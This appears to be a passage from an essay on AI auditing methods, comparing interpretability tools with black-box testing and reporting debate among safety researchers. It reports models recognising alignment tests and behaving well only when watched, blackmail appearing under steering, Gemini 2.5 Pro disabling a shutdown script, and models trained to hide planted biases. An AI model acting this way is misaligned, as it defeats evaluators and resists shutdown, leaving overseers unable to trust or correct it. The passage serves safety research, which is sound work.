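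*How to train your model organism* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with medical models that had planted biases. The more often a model mentioned its bias, the more easily an agent found it through conversation (correlation of 0.79). All three white-box tools helped the agent find racial bias, but steering made the agent worse at finding age bias. An auditor who doesn't already know the bias cannot tell from these results which tool to choose.

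### When a model recognises the test

White-box evidence made a clearer difference in Anthropic's pre-release checks of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved in 0% of the company's existing alignment tests. According to Google DeepMind, this was because the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction for test awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%.

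Behavioural tests alone could hardly have revealed this, since the model behaved well because it detected them. More realistic tests would help, but they are hard to write when a model can recognise text written by other models. But Lindsey's team did not need a detailed account of the mechanism. Their best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoder features did no better.

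If the direction contained something related to misbehaviour as well as awareness of tests, the steering itself could have caused some of the bad behaviour. Google DeepMind considers this unlikely here but thinks researchers should check for it. Choosing the direction was also difficult, because several directions stopped the model from saying it was in a test but did not lead to the blackmail that appeared with others. An auditor who looked only at what the model said might have chosen one of these and concluded that the model was safe.

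In another case, researchers at Google DeepMind explained a model's behaviour without examining its internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. The researchers had given it mathematical problems to finish, and its written reasoning showed that it was confused about whether finishing them or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, it always complied. They could test the explanation by changing one instruction, which takes less work than any experiment on activations. For Gemini 3 Pro's safety report, the team also read transcripts from the model's training and found some awareness of being evaluated.

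### Choosing methods by their results

From cases like these, Neel Nanda and his team at Google DeepMind conclude that researchers should stop deciding in advance which level is right. Their main goal is no longer to reverse-engineer networks completely. They now start from a problem that matters for safety and choose a "proxy task", a measurable version of the problem that can be studied in current models. For example, someone who wants to detect hidden goals in future systems could train a model to have a known goal and ask colleagues to find it. The team tries the simplest methods first, such as prompting or a linear probe, and develops more complicated ones only if those fail.

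This does not exclude work on mechanisms. Google DeepMind would welcome a complex method from reverse-engineering or singular learning theory if it worked on an important task. It considers autoencoders good for discovering things nobody expected. A task can also test understanding directly. For example, researchers who think they know why a model deceives people could predict the smallest prompt change that would stop the deception.

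The evidence so far fits quite well with the view that each method can be right for a different job, which arguments over the one right level tend to obscure. Probes worked best when researchers already knew the concept and had examples of it, features helped when they lacked these, and reading the model's own words worked when those words were informative.

Marks also favours practical tests, but thinks researchers have often chosen tasks where interpretability was unlikely to help. He expects it to be most useful when no available data can distinguish what we want a model to learn from something else it could learn. For example, if every professor in a set of biographies is a man and every nurse is a woman, a classifier trained on them could learn to recognise gender instead of profession, and no labelled example would show the difference. But a researcher who found the classifier's gender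 features could delete them.

Marks and colleagues had done this in earlier work, although someone later showed that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. A harder case is a model whose answers might reflect either its own beliefs or its estimate of the user's beliefs. If people can label an answer as correct only when they believe it, training rewards both kinds of answer equally. In principle, researchers could tell which kind a model gives by examining its internals. Another participant doubted that such problems would be common, because researchers could put the same effort into collecting better data. That seems right for the example of professors and nurses, but less so for questions that no person can answer.

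### What present tasks may leave out

The main objection to choosing methods by their results is that the tasks may be shallow. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that requiring researchers to beat a black-box baseline selects for work that clears that bar, whether or not it produces understanding. Nanda's team acknowledges a version of the problem. A lie detector that works only when a model admits it is about to lie could score perfectly on a benchmark and fail on a model that plans its lies more carefully.

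In the comments on the team's proposal, Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, argued that the most important discoveries rarely come from asking what will be useful. Isaac Newton and Charles Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Ngo worries that people who consider only plans expected to produce results within ten years will stop trying to understand intelligence. This is close to Benson-Tilsen's complaint that a good new idea may not improve anyone's predictions for a long time.

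Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that most progress comes from gradual improvements, and that many people expect such work to reduce the risk from AI substantially. In its proposal, the team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but believes that too many already do. The team also says that it learned little from spending six months improving autoencoders' scores on technical measures, and much more once it tried to use the autoencoders for something.

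Future systems that think in new ways are a more serious difficulty. If a model reasoned in activations instead of words, nobody could read its reasoning as the researchers read Gemini's. Google DeepMind considers detecting deception in such models extremely important, but hard to study productively while so little is known about what they will look like. Some of the black-box successes may therefore depend on present models reasoning in words, which later models might not do.

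Nanda's team replies that the first truly dangerous systems will probably be fairly similar to present language models. If they are not, nearly all experimental safety research would lose much of its value, and it is hard to know which basic science would still apply. The variety of mechanisms in small networks trained to add supports this last point. The team also suggests making present tasks harder in ways that imitate future systems. For example, researchers could show a model's answers only to a weaker model and agree not to read them themselves, as if the answers were too advanced for people to follow.

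*AuditBench* gives little support so far for the expectation that white-box methods become more valuable as models reveal less in conversation. On the models that had learned from conversations and received the stricter training against confessing, no tool, white-box or black-box, raised the agent's success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.
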